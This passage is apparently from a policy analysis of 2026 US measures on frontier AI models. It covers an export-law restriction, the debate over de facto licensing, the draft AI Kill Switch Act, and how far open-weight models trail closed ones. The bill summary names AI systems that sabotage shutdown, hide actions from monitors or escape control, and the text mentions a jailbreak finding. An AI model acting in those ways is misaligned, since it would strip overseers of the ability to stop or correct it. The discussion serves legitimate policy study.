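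Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a "green light" from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official cited President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which created a voluntary scheme for testing models up to 30 days before release and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

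*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. It notes that the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, so a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other's.

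Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, defended the June order before a House committee in July. He testified that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such a letter did not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets (S&P Global, 2026). Asked how the government would persuade the next company to cooperate, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

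That answer is hard to reconcile with the White House's. A company that has seen a rival lose its best model for 18 days is not entirely free to decline a request. Yet the arrangement may not qualify as "licensing", since a licensing system normally has published criteria and some form of appeal. On 18 June, four House members from both parties had asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and whether the department had tested other models against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

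Much of the dispute is about procedure. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily and that the June action may have been legitimate. Anthropic said in its first statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Rasser (2026) objects in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials had no proportionate remedy. An order to improve one classifier, for example, might have dealt with Amazon's finding without cutting off anyone's access to the model.

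### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July as H.R. 9917. A U.S. Congress draft dated ten days earlier applies to a company that meets three conditions:

- It runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices for cloud computing, or it runs a product that incorporates such a system.
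- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model or disabling one of its capabilities.

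The department could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", in which an AI system sabotaged a shutdown, hid its actions from a monitor, escaped control, or behaved in an unintended way that killed at least ten people or cost at least $100 million. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

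Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Ignoring an order for 18 days would cost at most $360 million. An app store that illegally supplied TikTok to a million Americans risked almost 14 times as much.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the June episode, when Commerce had to "awkwardly" use an export law. But the draft's emergency power probably would not have applied. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing Fable 5, the definition of a covered incident excludes structured testing, and nobody reported any resulting damage. It is less clear whether the power would cover the July attack on Hugging Face, because a court would have to decide whether a test that has left its controlled environment still counts as structured testing.

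The draft bill places no duties on app stores, operating systems or payment companies. That is sensible for a hosted model because the provider can do everything the bill asks without them. A cloud platform that sells access to another company's model seems to meet the first two conditions, so it would be covered if it earned enough from the technology. An expert quoted by TechTarget expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold.

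### Open-weight models catch up in months

In an August interview, Rep. Lieu said the "AI Kill Switch" bill would not affect open-weight models because a developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded (Rep. Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The draft does not explicitly exempt these models, so it might cover a very large company that hosts one. But an order to that company would stop only the copy on its own servers.

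This weakens a restriction on hosted models less if open-weight models are far behind them. Estimates of that gap from 2026 vary with the abilities they compare.

| Source | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December | General benchmark scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December | General benchmark scores, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January | General capabilities index | 4 months |
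| Epoch AI, 16 October | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days each open-weight model took to reach a score that a closed model had already achieved. The best one, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is about three months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months on its broader index and reports a longer lag on cybersecurity in *Open-weight models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the cybersecurity lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025.

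The June order was about hacking, so the cybersecurity figures apply. If a lag of six to seven months held for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a model with similar hacking ability would become free to download between about 9 December 2026 and 9 January 2027. A permanent ban on foreign users would then have given the government roughly half a year before *s* began to rise sharply.

A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to find and repair weaknesses, so Uren (2026) went too far in arguing, while the order was still in force, that progress in open-weight models had made the debate moot. An unnamed official quoted by Transformer made a similar argument for delay, saying that Fable 5 should stay locked until the government's national security systems were better protected, perhaps within weeks.

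However, publishing a repair can help attackers, even those who have only an open-weight model. Epoch AI reported in October that one such model, GLM 5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. The time that a restriction gains is therefore most useful to software makers that can update their users' machines quickly.

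### Hosts, clouds and download sites

Few people can run the strongest open-weight models, though anyone may download them. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If the model is compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, the weights alone fill 1.5 terabytes and would need at least 11 data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Most users will instead pay a company to run the model for them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that one such company, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day.

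Hosts are therefore intermediaries with much the same powers over their customers as Anthropic has over its own. But several hosts, some outside the United States, can offer the same model, and customers can often switch between them by changing a setting, as OpenClaw users can.

| Route to an open-weight model | Who can refuse | What the refusal leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A host that runs it | The host, for one customer or for all | Other hosts, including foreign ones |
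| Rented chips in a cloud | The cloud provider, if it learns what is running | Another cloud, or chips the user owns |
| A download site such as Hugging Face | The site | Other sites and every existing copy |
| The user's own machines | Nobody, once the files are there | Everything the hardware can run |

US law could reach the American companies in this table. The TikTok Act made hosting a forbidden app punishable, and Congress could write a similar rule for models. Officials and AI companies were debating restrictions on Chinese open-weight models by August 2026, according to Lieu's office. Hosts could easily apply a rule naming Kimi K3.1 Pro to the original files. Altered copies would be harder to identify, because a user can train the model a little further and upload it under a new name with files that no longer match. Hosts would have to test suspicious models for resemblance to the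 original, and they might reject lawful ones to be safe.

A cloud provider that only rents out chips knows even less. It sees who is paying and how hard the machines are working, but it normally doesn't look at customers' files, which may include medical records or trade secrets. Requiring it to search for one kind of file would expose all the others. Identity checks on customers who rent very large numbers of chips would be less intrusive, but they would miss anyone who needs only a dozen.

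The developer of an open-weight model has the last chance to limit it, before publishing the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in late October and promised the files for 4 November, so for about a week and a half it could still have withdrawn the model completely. It had also deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That may delay misuse, though people who have the weights can try to train the ability back in. Moonshot chose to do this, and a US order like Lutnick's could not have required a company in Beijing to do so.
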